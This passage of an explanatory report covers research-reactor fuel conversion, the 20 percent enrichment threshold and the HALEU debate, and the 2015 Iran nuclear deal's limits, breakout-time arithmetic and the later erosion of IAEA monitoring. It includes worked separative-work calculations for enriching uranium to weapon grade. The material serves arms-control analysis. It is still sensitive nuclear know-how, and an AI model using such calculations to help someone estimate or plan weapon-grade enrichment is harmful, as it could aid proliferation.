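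Eight major reactors still need new low-enriched fuels before they can convert. Five are American: the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, and reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The others are BR2 in Belgium, RHF in France and FRM II in Germany. According to the National Academies, these eight received about 370 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. In 2016 the programme expected to convert the last American reactor by 2032. In June 2026 the American nuclear regulator (NRC) and NNSA were still discussing how to qualify the new fuel and prepare the MIT, Missouri and NIST reactors, according to the notice for the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026).

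The National Academies blamed the delays partly on management, saying that fuel developers had involved manufacturers too late and had chosen a foil that was difficult to produce. The Oak Ridge reactor is the hardest case because its fuel plates are curved, vary in thickness and contain an added neutron absorber. In 2014 the manufacturer estimated that LEU fuel for it would cost 81 percent more to make than the existing HEU fuel. The estimated increases were 28 percent for Missouri and 20 percent for NIST, while the Idaho and MIT fuels would cost slightly less. All these figures were based on the assumption that the manufacturer would reject only about a tenth of the foils and plates, which the National Academies considered too optimistic.

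The FRM II reactor uses HEU in a dense silicide fuel that the American programme had developed so that reactors could stop using HEU. The extra density helps to provide an intense neutron source. To keep its performance, the reactor would need uranium enriched to 50 or 60 percent with standard silicide, or about 30 percent with uranium-molybdenum powder. Only uranium-molybdenum foil would bring the enrichment below 20 percent.

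Technical difficulty does not explain every exception. A General Electric test reactor in California could have used an existing LEU fuel, but a legal dispute between the company and the Energy Department held up talks. North Korea has refused to discuss its research reactors. Kazakhstan is cooperating, but its unusual IGR reactor needs its own type of fuel. In January 2026, Kazakh engineers were still working with American specialists on how to produce that fuel, according to *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026).

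Operators could have switched to less enriched fuel as an interim step, though it would still have been HEU. The National Academies estimated that nearly all the high-performance reactors could switch to existing silicide fuel at 30 to 45 percent enrichment within about five years, which would avoid shipping more than three tonnes of weapon-grade uranium over 17 years. The programme had considered 45 percent fuel in its early days but almost never used it, because full conversion seemed close. Ten years after the National Academies raised the idea again, the American reactors have still not converted, so the case for the interim fuel looks stronger now than it did then.

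### Why the line is at 20 percent

Whether a halfway step is worth taking depends on how the danger changes with enrichment. One measure of that danger is the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. For a bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium, it is about 50 kilograms. It is three to four times as large at 45 percent enrichment and 12 to 15 times as large at 20 percent. The critical mass rises gradually as enrichment falls, and the National Academies acknowledge that there is no distinct threshold at 20 percent.

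A less enriched core also needs more fuel, which offsets part of the benefit. The National Academies compare the two effects using calculations by Glaser, a physicist at Princeton. In the table, weapon-grade fuel is set to 1 in each column. The last column divides the fuel a reactor uses by the amount needed for a weapon, so it shows how many weapons' worth of uranium passes through the reactor.

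| Enrichment | Fuel the reactor uses | Uranium needed for a weapon | Weapons' worth of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| 27% | 3.3 | 8.2 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 13.6 | 0.32 |

By this measure, converting to 20 percent enriched fuel removes about two-thirds of the risk, and converting to 45 percent achieves more than half of that reduction. The measure understates the benefit because it ignores how much harder it becomes to build a weapon as enrichment falls. The National Academies consider weapons use impractical below 20 percent.

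Lowering enrichment much below 20 percent would increase a reactor's plutonium output. Arak's original 40-megawatt design, which used natural uranium, would have made about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. A similar reactor with weapon-grade fuel would make less than 100 grams a year but would need about 30 kilograms of fresh HEU. The combined risk from plutonium and fresh fuel is lowest at around 20 percent enrichment. In *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, Glaser (2006) confirmed that the existing limit was useful on these grounds and criticised proposals to fuel new reactors with uranium enriched to 20–50 percent.

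Conversion does much more to stop terrorists and states without enrichment plants than to stop states that can enrich uranium. Low-enriched fuel is kept below 20 percent enrichment, but reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to make weapon-grade material, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A state with even a small enrichment plant could finish the work quickly.

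The 20 percent line was a compromise. Brown and Glaser trace it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. Hafstad considered uranium enriched to 10 percent safe in any quantity, and he proposed limiting how much uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent any one country could hold. He accepted the higher enrichment because it would let exported reactors work well without great expense. The limit on quantity soon proved impractical because a single reactor of a popular American type could approach or exceed it. Officials dropped the limit and later forgot it. By 1980 an international evaluation described 20 percent as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" with no mention of quantity. Hafstad's proposal covered both enrichment and quantity, and a rule for AI pods might also need to limit both their links and their number.

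### The dispute over HALEU

Quantity matters again because of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Converted research reactors use HALEU at 19.75 percent, usually in small amounts. Many proposed power reactors would also use it, and *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) estimates their needs at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

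In an article in *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued that uranium enriched to well below 20 percent could be used in a practical weapon, and that a single new reactor might contain enough of it. In their view, regulators had been able to overlook this because research reactors held so little. They called for a new study by American weapons laboratories, followed by an independent review. Based on the information already available, they favoured limiting power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment. They warned that without such a limit, countries with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb". If they are right, the three to twelve months that the IAEA allows for turning LEU into bomb components would be far too long for a large HALEU stock.

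The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents nuclear professionals, called the warning inflammatory. It said that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that IAEA safeguards had worked. It also objected to the United States changing an internationally accepted limit on its own. This record is real, but it comes mostly from reactors with small stocks of HALEU, so it is weak evidence about power reactors that would hold far more.

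A stronger reply is that a lower limit would harm reactor design. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, argued that Kemp and colleagues had exaggerated the risk and dealt with this harm in one sentence, which relied on a study of very small reactors. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, need uranium enriched to more than 12 percent. Under a lower limit, their designers would have to abandon them or use plutonium, which could be worse for non-proliferation. Some small high-temperature reactors would also become unworkable. Neither limit constrains ordinary power reactors, because their fuel is enriched to well below both.

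Outsiders cannot settle how difficult it would be to build a weapon with HALEU because the relevant evidence is classified. Cosgrove and Read accepted that a new study was reasonable but objected to assuming it would recommend a lower limit. Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, said in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025) that the agency was completing plans to commission a National Academies report.

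The US Energy Department has meanwhile awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build capacity to produce HALEU, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Once companies have built plants and reactors around 19.75 percent fuel, lowering the limit will cost much more. Governments could instead keep the limit and guard the material more strictly, which is an extrinsic measure. Present rules for HALEU are meant to detect theft early. Kemp and colleagues want large stocks of more highly enriched HALEU to receive the same protection as HEU, whose guards must prevent theft. That would address terrorists but would do little to stop a government from using its own fuel for a weapon.

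## How did the Iran nuclear deal limit centrifuges and their arrangement?

Low-enriched fuel does little to restrain a state that can enrich uranium itself, so negotiators limited Iran's enrichment plants. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges and had to leave them in the piping it already used to make reactor-grade uranium. It could also keep only about a fifth of the low-enriched uranium that one bomb would require. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to about a year, and keep it there for ten years.

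### How piping determines what a cascade makes

Operators connect the centrifuges of a cascade in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to process more gas (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). Centrifuges connected in parallel form a stage, which sends its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one.

Designers choose the number and size of the stages to suit a particular product. Turning natural uranium into reactor fuel takes relatively few stages, but each needs many machines to process the large volume of gas. Turning reactor fuel into weapon-grade uranium takes more stages with fewer machines in each, because most of the uranium-238 has already been removed. The pipes between the machines fix this layout, so a cascade is most efficient at making the product it was built for.

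A cascade designed for low enrichment can still make more highly enriched uranium. The simplest method is to collect the cascade's product and feed it through again, known as batch recycling. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, so an operator can flush it in less than an hour and start the next pass within days. But recycling wastes much of the machines' enrichment capacity, because the layout does not suit the richer gas. The operator could instead link cascades in series, so that the product of one feeds the next, or replace the pipework to make longer, narrower cascades. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated both recycling and linking for a typical early machine.

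For a plant with about 5,900 early centrifuges, Wood and colleagues estimated that repiping some of the cascades would produce more than twice as much weapon-grade uranium in a year as recycling would. But replacing the pipework could delay the start of production by several weeks or months. Piping designed for reactor fuel therefore slows a state down, because the state must either rebuild the plant or use it inefficiently.

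### The limits in the agreement

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges at two sites. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* lists more than 16,000 at Natanz, in a plant with room for over 50,000. The rest were at Fordow, a smaller plant that Iran had built inside a mountain and kept secret until Western intelligence services found it. Most of the centrifuges at the two sites were IR-1s, a model based on an old Dutch design that Iran had acquired from Pakistan. About 1,000 were IR-2ms, which can do several times as much enrichment work.

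The EEAS annex sets out the limits, which ran from January 2016.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges in at most 30 cascades, in their existing configurations | 10 years |
| Advanced centrifuges | tests with uranium on four models only, in small numbers | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | at most 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium stock | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
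| Fordow | no uranium, and at most 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges | 15 years |
| Surplus centrifuges | in storage under continuous IAEA monitoring | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotors | IAEA monitoring of rotor parts and the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring of all supplies | 25 years |

Without the reference to existing configurations, Iran could have kept to 5,060 machines but rearranged them to make weapon-grade uranium. Iran also had to remove the surplus machines, along with their pipes, valves and electrical drives, and store them in a monitored hall at Natanz. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Iran removed more than 13,000 machines. Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace one that the IAEA had confirmed was broken.

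At Fordow, Iran kept six cascades in one wing and stripped the other. Two of the six, with 348 machines between them, were to produce stable isotopes of other elements in a joint project with Russia. The other four were eventually to stand idle. They kept most of their equipment, but Iran had to remove the pipes that could connect one cascade to another in series, and the IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that it had done so. To link the cascades, Iran would have had to reinstall the pipes in a building that inspectors could visit every day.

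The agreement also limited research partly through pipework. Iran could test a single IR-5, up to ten IR-4s, and small groups of its newer IR-6 and IR-8 machines, which could grow to 30 machines each after eight and a half years. While an IR-6 or IR-8 cascade ran, welded pipes had to mix its enriched and depleted gas back together, so Iran could learn how well the machines worked without collecting any enriched uranium. Iran disabled an older test cascade by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

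Some of these changes were easier for Iran to undo than others. It could put stored machines and pipes back, but it could not easily reuse pipes full of resin. Iran could reverse the enrichment limits in a few months to a few years, according to *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore, 2015), a Harvard assessment whose contributors disagreed about whether Congress should accept the agreement. Other governments would have learned of a reversal quickly.

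The IAEA monitored rotors because Iran might build centrifuges for a secret plant. The rotor is the tube that spins inside a centrifuge, and some designs join several short tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, which inspectors could count and number. It also had to declare the equipment that made them. By February 2016 the IAEA was monitoring that equipment continuously and had found Iran within all its enrichment limits. The agency expected verification of the deal to cost €9.2 million a year.

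### Calculating the work needed for a bomb

To estimate breakout time, analysts compare the separative work a bomb requires with the amount a plant can do in a year. Wood and colleagues give the standard formula, which uses a value function derived by the physicist Paul Dirac:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of the product, the waste and the feed (the uranium that goes in), and p, w and f are the share of uranium-235 in each. The value function V is zero when uranium contains equal amounts of the two isotopes, and it rises as the proportions become more unequal. Separative work measures how much separating the isotopes raises the total value of the material.

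The waste, usually called tails, still contains some uranium-235. Since no uranium disappears in the process, the amount of feed for each kilogram of product is:

F / P = (p − w) / (f − w)

Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a blog post on Iranian breakout times, applies these equations to the deal. Suppose Iran wants uranium enriched to 90 percent, starts with its 3.67 percent uranium and leaves tails of 1.5 percent. Each kilogram of product needs (0.90 − 0.015) / (0.0367 − 0.015), or 40.8 kilograms of feed, and leaves 39.8 kilograms of tails. The separative work for that kilogram is:

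(1 × 1.758) + (39.8 × 4.059) − (40.8 × 3.028) = about 40 SWU

A bomb's worth, taken here as 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, therefore needs about 1,000 kilograms of feed and 1,000 SWU. (The IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms refers to the uranium-235 alone, which would require slightly more.)

Iran would first have to make the 1,000 kilograms of feed from natural uranium. With tails of 0.3 percent, each kilogram takes about 4.7 SWU, so the whole amount takes about 4,700 SWU.

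| Step | Uranium going in | Uranium coming out | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 3.67% | over 8,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 4,700 SWU |
| 3.67% to 90% | 1,000 kg | 25 kg | 1,000 SWU |

More than four fifths of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent goes into reaching reactor grade, 3.67 percent, because enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent, only 26 remain, and the plant has already discarded seven eighths of the material it started with.

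Leaving more uranium-235 in the tails reduces the enrichment work but requires more feed. Tails of 1.5 percent contain twice as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, so this route wastes material to save time. A state with plenty of low-enriched uranium could accept that loss. One with a small stock might enrich it to 20 percent first and then to 90, which would use the material more efficiently but take longer.

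### Why the stock limit mattered as much as the machine count

A state with a stock of low-enriched uranium has already done some of the separative work needed for a bomb. The deal allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium, so a limit on centrifuges alone would have let it accumulate enough low-enriched uranium over time to make a bomb with further enrichment. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in gas and oxide form, according to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. That was enough for about six bombs if enriched further.

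The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contained about 203 kilograms of uranium; the rest was fluorine. That was a fifth of the feed in the worked example and represented about 950 SWU of enrichment already done. Iran would have had to do the other 4,750 SWU after deciding to break out. At one SWU per machine per year, its 5,060 centrifuges would have needed a little over 11 months.

The same calculation shows what would have happened if the deal had limited only the centrifuges or only the uranium stock. The figures below assume that every centrifuge is an IR-1 doing one SWU a year and that the whole plant is used to enrich uranium for a bomb from the first day.

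| | 300 kg of low-enriched gas | 1,500 kg or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges | 11 months | 2.4 months |
| 19,000 centrifuges | 3 months | less than 3 weeks |

Either limit alone would have left Iran with a breakout time of about three months or less, roughly the US government's estimate before the deal. That estimate was longer than the three weeks in the table, partly because many of Iran's installed centrifuges were not running and rearranging cascades would have taken time.

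A growing stock of low-enriched uranium could have weakened the deal without any change to the plant. Iran was producing about 100 kilograms a month, and keeping the surplus at that rate would eventually have cut breakout time to half a year, according to a Belfer Center policy brief. With the stock held at 300 kilograms, Iran would have needed 13 times its permitted capacity to break out in four weeks, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*.

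The stockpile limit also depended on the enrichment cap. At 3.67 percent, 300 kilograms of gas contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. At 19.75 percent, the same weight would contain 40 kilograms, more than enough for a bomb.

Iran already had uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which it used in a research reactor in Tehran. The deal required Iran to make this material into fuel plates, dilute it or send it abroad, and it banned any plant for turning the plates back into gas. If Iran needed more for the reactor, foreign suppliers would deliver about 5 kilograms at a time. They would send the next batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had made the previous batch into fuel or into targets for producing isotopes.

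Wood and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2008. They estimated that starting with enriched gas made breakout about three times faster, and wanted states to store enriched uranium away from the plant, in a form that could not be fed directly back into the centrifuges. They warned that this would help only with small plants, because a large one could quickly enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb.

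### How solid was the one-year figure?

American negotiators chose the breakout time first and then looked for limits that would produce it. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), their instructions were to secure a breakout time of one year and maintain it for a decade or more. Hinderstein (2025), in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks*, writes that the deal's nuclear terms were "built (and sold)" on the concept of breakout time. Because the target was a length of time, negotiators could trade one limit against another, offsetting a larger stockpile of enriched uranium with fewer centrifuges.

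The simple calculation above gives about 11 months, but it assumes that Iran adds no centrifuges and loses no time rearranging its cascades. Strategic Simplicity relaxes both assumptions. If Iran installed two more IR-1 cascades each month, it would have 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium after about seven months and could enrich it to weapon grade in just under two more months. Rearranging the cascades would bring the total closer to a year. The post treats the 300-kilogram limit as a limit on uranium rather than gas, and correcting this would add about three weeks.

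Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued before the deal was final that the true figure would be three months. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, he agreed that the official assumptions led to a year, but he rejected three of them. He thought a bomb could use about half as much uranium, reducing the time to six months. He estimated that converting some of Iran's nearly 20 percent uranium back into gas would reduce it to four months, and reinstalling stored centrifuges would reduce it to three.

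In the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, Graham Allison and Gary Samore disputed each point. They said most experts expected a country's first bomb to need more material than an experienced designer would use. They also said Iran would have to dilute or export its enriched uranium, and would need weeks or months to reassemble stored centrifuges while inspectors watched.

The final text largely settled the argument about uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent in their favour. By January 2016 the IAEA had verified that Iran had diluted this material, exported it or made it into fuel. All the fuel made for the Tehran reactor had also been irradiated, which would have made it hard to handle. How much uranium a first Iranian bomb would have used is still a matter of judgement.

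Kuperman's point about the stored centrifuges was stronger. Iran's past record suggests it could not have reinstalled all of them within a year. Brookings notes that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 machines in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the following year. But Iran would not have needed them all, because the 1,000 or so IR-2ms could have added capacity equal to well over half that of the permitted plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) reports that the official 12-month breakout estimate was based on Iran leaving these machines in storage. The institute thought Iran would probably reinstall them in a breakout, which would cut the time to seven months.

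Destroying the surplus would have removed this shortcut, and Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its old IR-1s. Brookings argues that this would have been a mistake because IR-1s break often. Without spares, Iran would have demanded factories to make replacements, and legitimate production would have made it harder to spot parts intended for a secret plant. This is a good reason to keep spare IR-1s, but it does not apply to the IR-2ms, which could not replace IR-1s. Leaving the IR-2ms intact was a serious concession, judging by the seven-month estimate.

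The agreement also limited the number of centrifuges rather than the work they could do. In the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, and Simon Henderson noted that American officials assumed each IR-1 produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. A statement by Iran's nuclear chief implied as much as 1.3, which they thought could reduce breakout time to seven or eight months. They wanted a limit of 5,000 SWU a year for the whole plant. Brookings considered one SWU per machine reasonable because it matched the machines' performance over eight years when Iran had little reason to hold back. Even so, unlike the limit on numbers, a limit on total work would have covered any improvement in the machines.

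Breakout time also leaves out much of the work of building a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that it ends when Iran has enough enriched gas for one bomb. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape it, assemble the bomb and fit it to a missile, which could take several months or longer. A government would also be unlikely to risk war for a single untested weapon, and making several would take longer. But the steps after enrichment are easier to hide, so other governments could not count on having that extra time to act.

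Heinonen and Henderson expected several months of the year to pass before the IAEA and American agencies established a violation, political leaders accepted the finding, and those leaders persuaded other countries. An obvious breakout at Natanz, with inspectors expelled or seals broken, would shorten this process considerably.

### Expiry dates, research and secret sites

The deal's limit on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and its limits on stock and enrichment five years later. President Trump named these expiry dates among the deal's "many serious flaws" in October 2017, months before the United States left it. A confidential Iranian plan for the years after the centrifuge limit, obtained by the Associated Press in 2016, called for replacing the IR-1 centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 more powerful ones by the end of the deal's 13th year. The Institute for Science and International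 Security calculated that this would roughly triple the plant's capacity and cut breakout time to four months.

This contradicts the Arms Control Association's claim that limits on advanced machines would keep Iran's total capacity unchanged in years 11 to 13. Samore was more accurate in expecting breakout time to decline, though contributors to the Harvard assessment disagreed about by how much. Some thought it would be a few months by year 15, and others thought it could be a few weeks.

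After year 15, Iran could have built an enrichment plant large enough to fuel a power station, which would have made breakout much easier. A large power reactor needs about 120,000 SWU a year, compared with the 5,000 or so needed for a bomb, according to the Washington Institute. A plant of that size could enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb in under three weeks. Iran could accept a much smaller plant in 2015 because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power station, but the capacity limit would have prevented Iran from making its own fuel later.

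Lewis replied that the deal had no single expiry date. Monitoring would have continued for 20 years for rotors and 25 years for uranium ore, and some commitments were permanent, including a ban on research that could contribute to a nuclear weapon. He also argued that it was odd to abandon the agreement because some limits ended too soon, since that would end all of them at once. Lewis wanted the deal's monitoring to become standard for every country, so that Iran would remain under it after the special terms expired. That would have preserved some of the warning, but not the year of delay, which came from the limits on machines and material.

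Critics of the research terms worried that Iran would be ready to expand the moment the limits ended. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* warned of a "surge capacity" because Iran could start making IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges at the end of year 8. The annex allowed up to 200 of each a year, but without rotors until the end of year 10, so they could not have enriched uranium before then. Two years of production would have yielded parts for 800 machines. Once Iran added the rotors, these could have done about one and a half times as much enrichment work as the 5,060 IR-1s, based on output estimates from the Institute for Science and International Security. The IR-8 estimate was only a projection in 2016, because Iran had not yet tested the machine with uranium.

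A secret plant would have avoided the limits at Natanz. According to the Arms Control Association, American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to make weapon-grade uranium at an undeclared site than at an inspected one. Centrifuge plants are easy to hide. Wood and colleagues calculate that they use about as much power per square metre as a food-service building, and that the traces of gas they release are undetectable more than a few kilometres away. The Washington Institute warned that Iran could also make low-enriched uranium at Natanz and finish enriching it in a small hidden plant.

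To guard against a secret plant, the deal tracked the supplies one would need. Monitoring rotor production made it harder to divert centrifuges, and monitoring ore made it harder to divert uranium. The small stock limited what Iran could take from Natanz. To avoid all three controls, Iran would have needed a hidden supply chain as well as a hidden plant, with more sites and people for intelligence services to find. Perkovich argued that together these measures made detection more likely.

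If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it could ask to visit. Iran could object, but five of the eight members of the commission overseeing the deal could decide how to resolve the matter, and Iran would have to comply within 24 days of the original request. This procedure depended on inspectors or intelligence services knowing where to look. The one-year estimate was based only on the machines and uranium Iran had declared, so it did not apply to a secret plant that nobody suspected.

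## What happened when the Iran limits stopped being observed?

Iran dropped the limits in stages from 2019, and it took only days to undo several of them. Inspectors saw almost every change at the declared enrichment plants as it happened or soon afterwards. But from February 2021 they could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, and since the bombing of June 2025 they have been unable to establish where its highly enriched uranium is. Iran has also learned to build better centrifuges and install them faster. By one estimate, even a deal that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would now give a breakout time of only six to seven months, compared with about a year in 2015.

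### From the American withdrawal to 60 percent enrichment

The United States announced on 8 May 2018 that it would leave the agreement. Exactly a year later, Iran said it would stop carrying out some of its commitments. According to the IAEA, Iran had exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium by 1 July 2019 and was enriching beyond 3.67 percent a week later. Neither step needed new equipment, because Iran could keep the uranium it was already making and run the same centrifuges to a slightly higher enrichment. In November, Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow, where the agreement had banned enrichment.

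Iran's next step, enrichment to 20 percent, required reconnecting the cascades that the deal had separated at Fordow. By January 2021 the plant's six cascades were running as three linked pairs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confined to 'piecemeal' updates from Iran, says Grossi*. Iran had told the IAEA of its plans on 31 December and started on 4 January. IRNA's *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021) quotes Iran's atomic energy spokesman as saying that the job took 12 hours, though it is unclear whether this included reconnecting the pipes. Iran made the change openly, with inspectors there to remove the IAEA's seal from the cylinder of uranium to be fed in, according to AFP's *Iran has started enriching uranium to 20 percent* (2021).

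Three months later, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. On 13 April 2021 it told the IAEA (2021) that two cascades at the Natanz pilot plant, one of IR-4 centrifuges and one of IR-6s, would make 60 percent uranium as well as the 5 percent they were already making. The next day, inspectors found the preparations almost complete, and by 17 April Iran was producing the material. Murphy (2021), in *Iran Cuts Number of Centrifuges Enriching Uranium to 60% Purity*, reported that by 21 April only the IR-6 cascade was making 60 percent uranium, while the IR-4 cascade enriched the IR-6 cascade's waste to 20 percent.

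Installing new centrifuges took longer than rearranging existing ones. In December 2020 the main plant at Natanz had 30 cascades of IR-1s and one cascade of the more powerful IR-2ms, and Iran told the IAEA (2020) that it would add three more IR-2m cascades. By late August 2021 inspectors counted six IR-2m cascades and two IR-4 cascades. Six cascades hold 1,044 machines, about as many IR-2ms as Iran had put into storage under the deal. Critics had warned that Iran would reinstall those machines in a breakout. Inspectors could not confirm where the machines in the new cascades came from, because they had lost access to recordings from the storage hall in February 2021. By May 2023 the plant had 28 cascades of advanced centrifuges, according to the IAEA (2023).

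The deal barred Iran from changing the piping of 30 IR-1 cascades, and Iran left them as they were until August 2022, more than three years after its first breach. It then added 120 machines to some of them. Iran had not needed to repipe the old cascades, because it could use them to make low-enriched uranium and enrich that further in newer cascades. The piping limit therefore no longer restricted what Iran could make.

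### The end of monitoring

IAEA cameras had recorded Iran's production of centrifuge rotors and its stored centrifuges. On 23 February 2021, under a new law, Iran stopped giving the agency access to these recordings. The IAEA negotiated a temporary arrangement in which the equipment would keep recording and Iran would store the data, so that inspectors could later fill the gap in their records.

Equipment that does not send its data to the IAEA's headquarters needs servicing and new storage media every three months, and the Arms Control Association notes that this period ran out in late August 2021. By then, Iran had removed four cameras from a workshop at Karaj that made rotor parts, after an incident there in June. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was in pieces and its recording unit and storage medium were missing.

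In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the equipment it had installed for the deal. Within three days the agency took out 27 cameras and the instrument that continuously measured enrichment at Natanz. It later said it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. Even if Iran returned to the deal, inspectors would have to start a new inventory, and they could not rule out that production had been much higher than before. The IAEA put cameras into workshops at Isfahan in May 2023, but they could not show what Iran had made in the meantime.

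Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, and by November 2023 they had checked Iran's enrichment capacity within the previous month, but they had not verified centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021 (IAEA, 2023). This gap was serious because monitoring centrifuge rotors was one of the deal's main protections against a secret plant. The IAEA knew immediately that this monitoring had stopped, but it could not find out what Iran built afterwards.

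### The undeclared change at Fordow

In January 2023 Iran changed the connections between two cascades at Fordow, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges, without telling the IAEA. This tested whether inspectors could detect a change of configuration. One cascade had modified pipework that let Iran rearrange it more quickly and easily, which the 2015 limits on pipework were meant to prevent.

Iran had declared in November 2022 that it would connect the two cascades to enrich uranium from 5 percent to 60 percent. Inspectors confirmed the arrangement on 22 November, and the IAEA told Iran three days later that it would inspect the plant more often. Some of these visits were unannounced, which can mean two hours' notice.

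Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023, and Iran changed the connections between the cascades later that day. On their next unannounced visit, on 21 January, inspectors found the cascades linked in a way that the IAEA described as substantially different from Iran's declaration. The 60 percent uranium was now coming out of the modified cascade instead of the one with ordinary pipework. Iran confirmed the date of the switch only after inspectors had discovered the change.

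The IAEA told Iran that it should have declared the change beforehand. An Iranian spokesman, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*, replied that Iran had specified all its enrichment modes in November and had done nothing new that it needed to report.

On 22 January inspectors also took environmental samples, which pick up microscopic particles, at the point where the enriched uranium leaves the cascades. The laboratory found particles containing up to 83.7 percent uranium-235. Iran said in February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it began making 60 percent uranium at Fordow or when it replaced a feed cylinder. Such fluctuations do occur, and samples taken soon after Iran began 60 percent enrichment at Natanz in 2021 had shown up to 63 percent. The Fordow reading was much further from the declared level. TimesLIVE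 (2023) called the spike relatively large but accepted that it could have been accidental.

The IAEA then sampled the cylinder that had collected the plant's most enriched uranium since November and found nothing above 60 percent. It also found no sign that Iran was accumulating material enriched above that level. On 30 March it told Iran that the information provided was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023) objected that the agency had published no details of its findings. The agency's wording doesn't settle whether the spike was an accident, but the samples are good evidence that Iran had not built up a stock at 84 percent.

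Inspectors detected the changes at Fordow in favourable conditions, since they had recently increased their visits and knew which cascades to look at. They took five days to find the new connections and up to four weeks to learn about the particles. Those five days mattered more than they would have in 2015, because Iran now had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Turning that material into 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium takes about 56 SWU by the formula in the previous section, if the tails contain 20 percent uranium-235. At around six SWU a year per machine, the two cascades could have done about half of that work in the five days between the two visits.

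### Bombing, sanctions and stalled talks

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from about 88 kilograms in February 2023 to an estimated 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. The June 2025 stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the quantity that the IAEA considers significant for a weapon. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much Iran has now or where it is.

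Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on that date, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. The IAEA had planned to visit a fourth, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing began. Iran had declared this plant only the day before, and inspectors have never seen it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

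The strikes removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but Iran then refused to let inspectors return to the bombed sites, so the IAEA lost its remaining checks on the uranium Iran had already enriched. That stock is the more urgent problem, because a small plant could finish enriching it.

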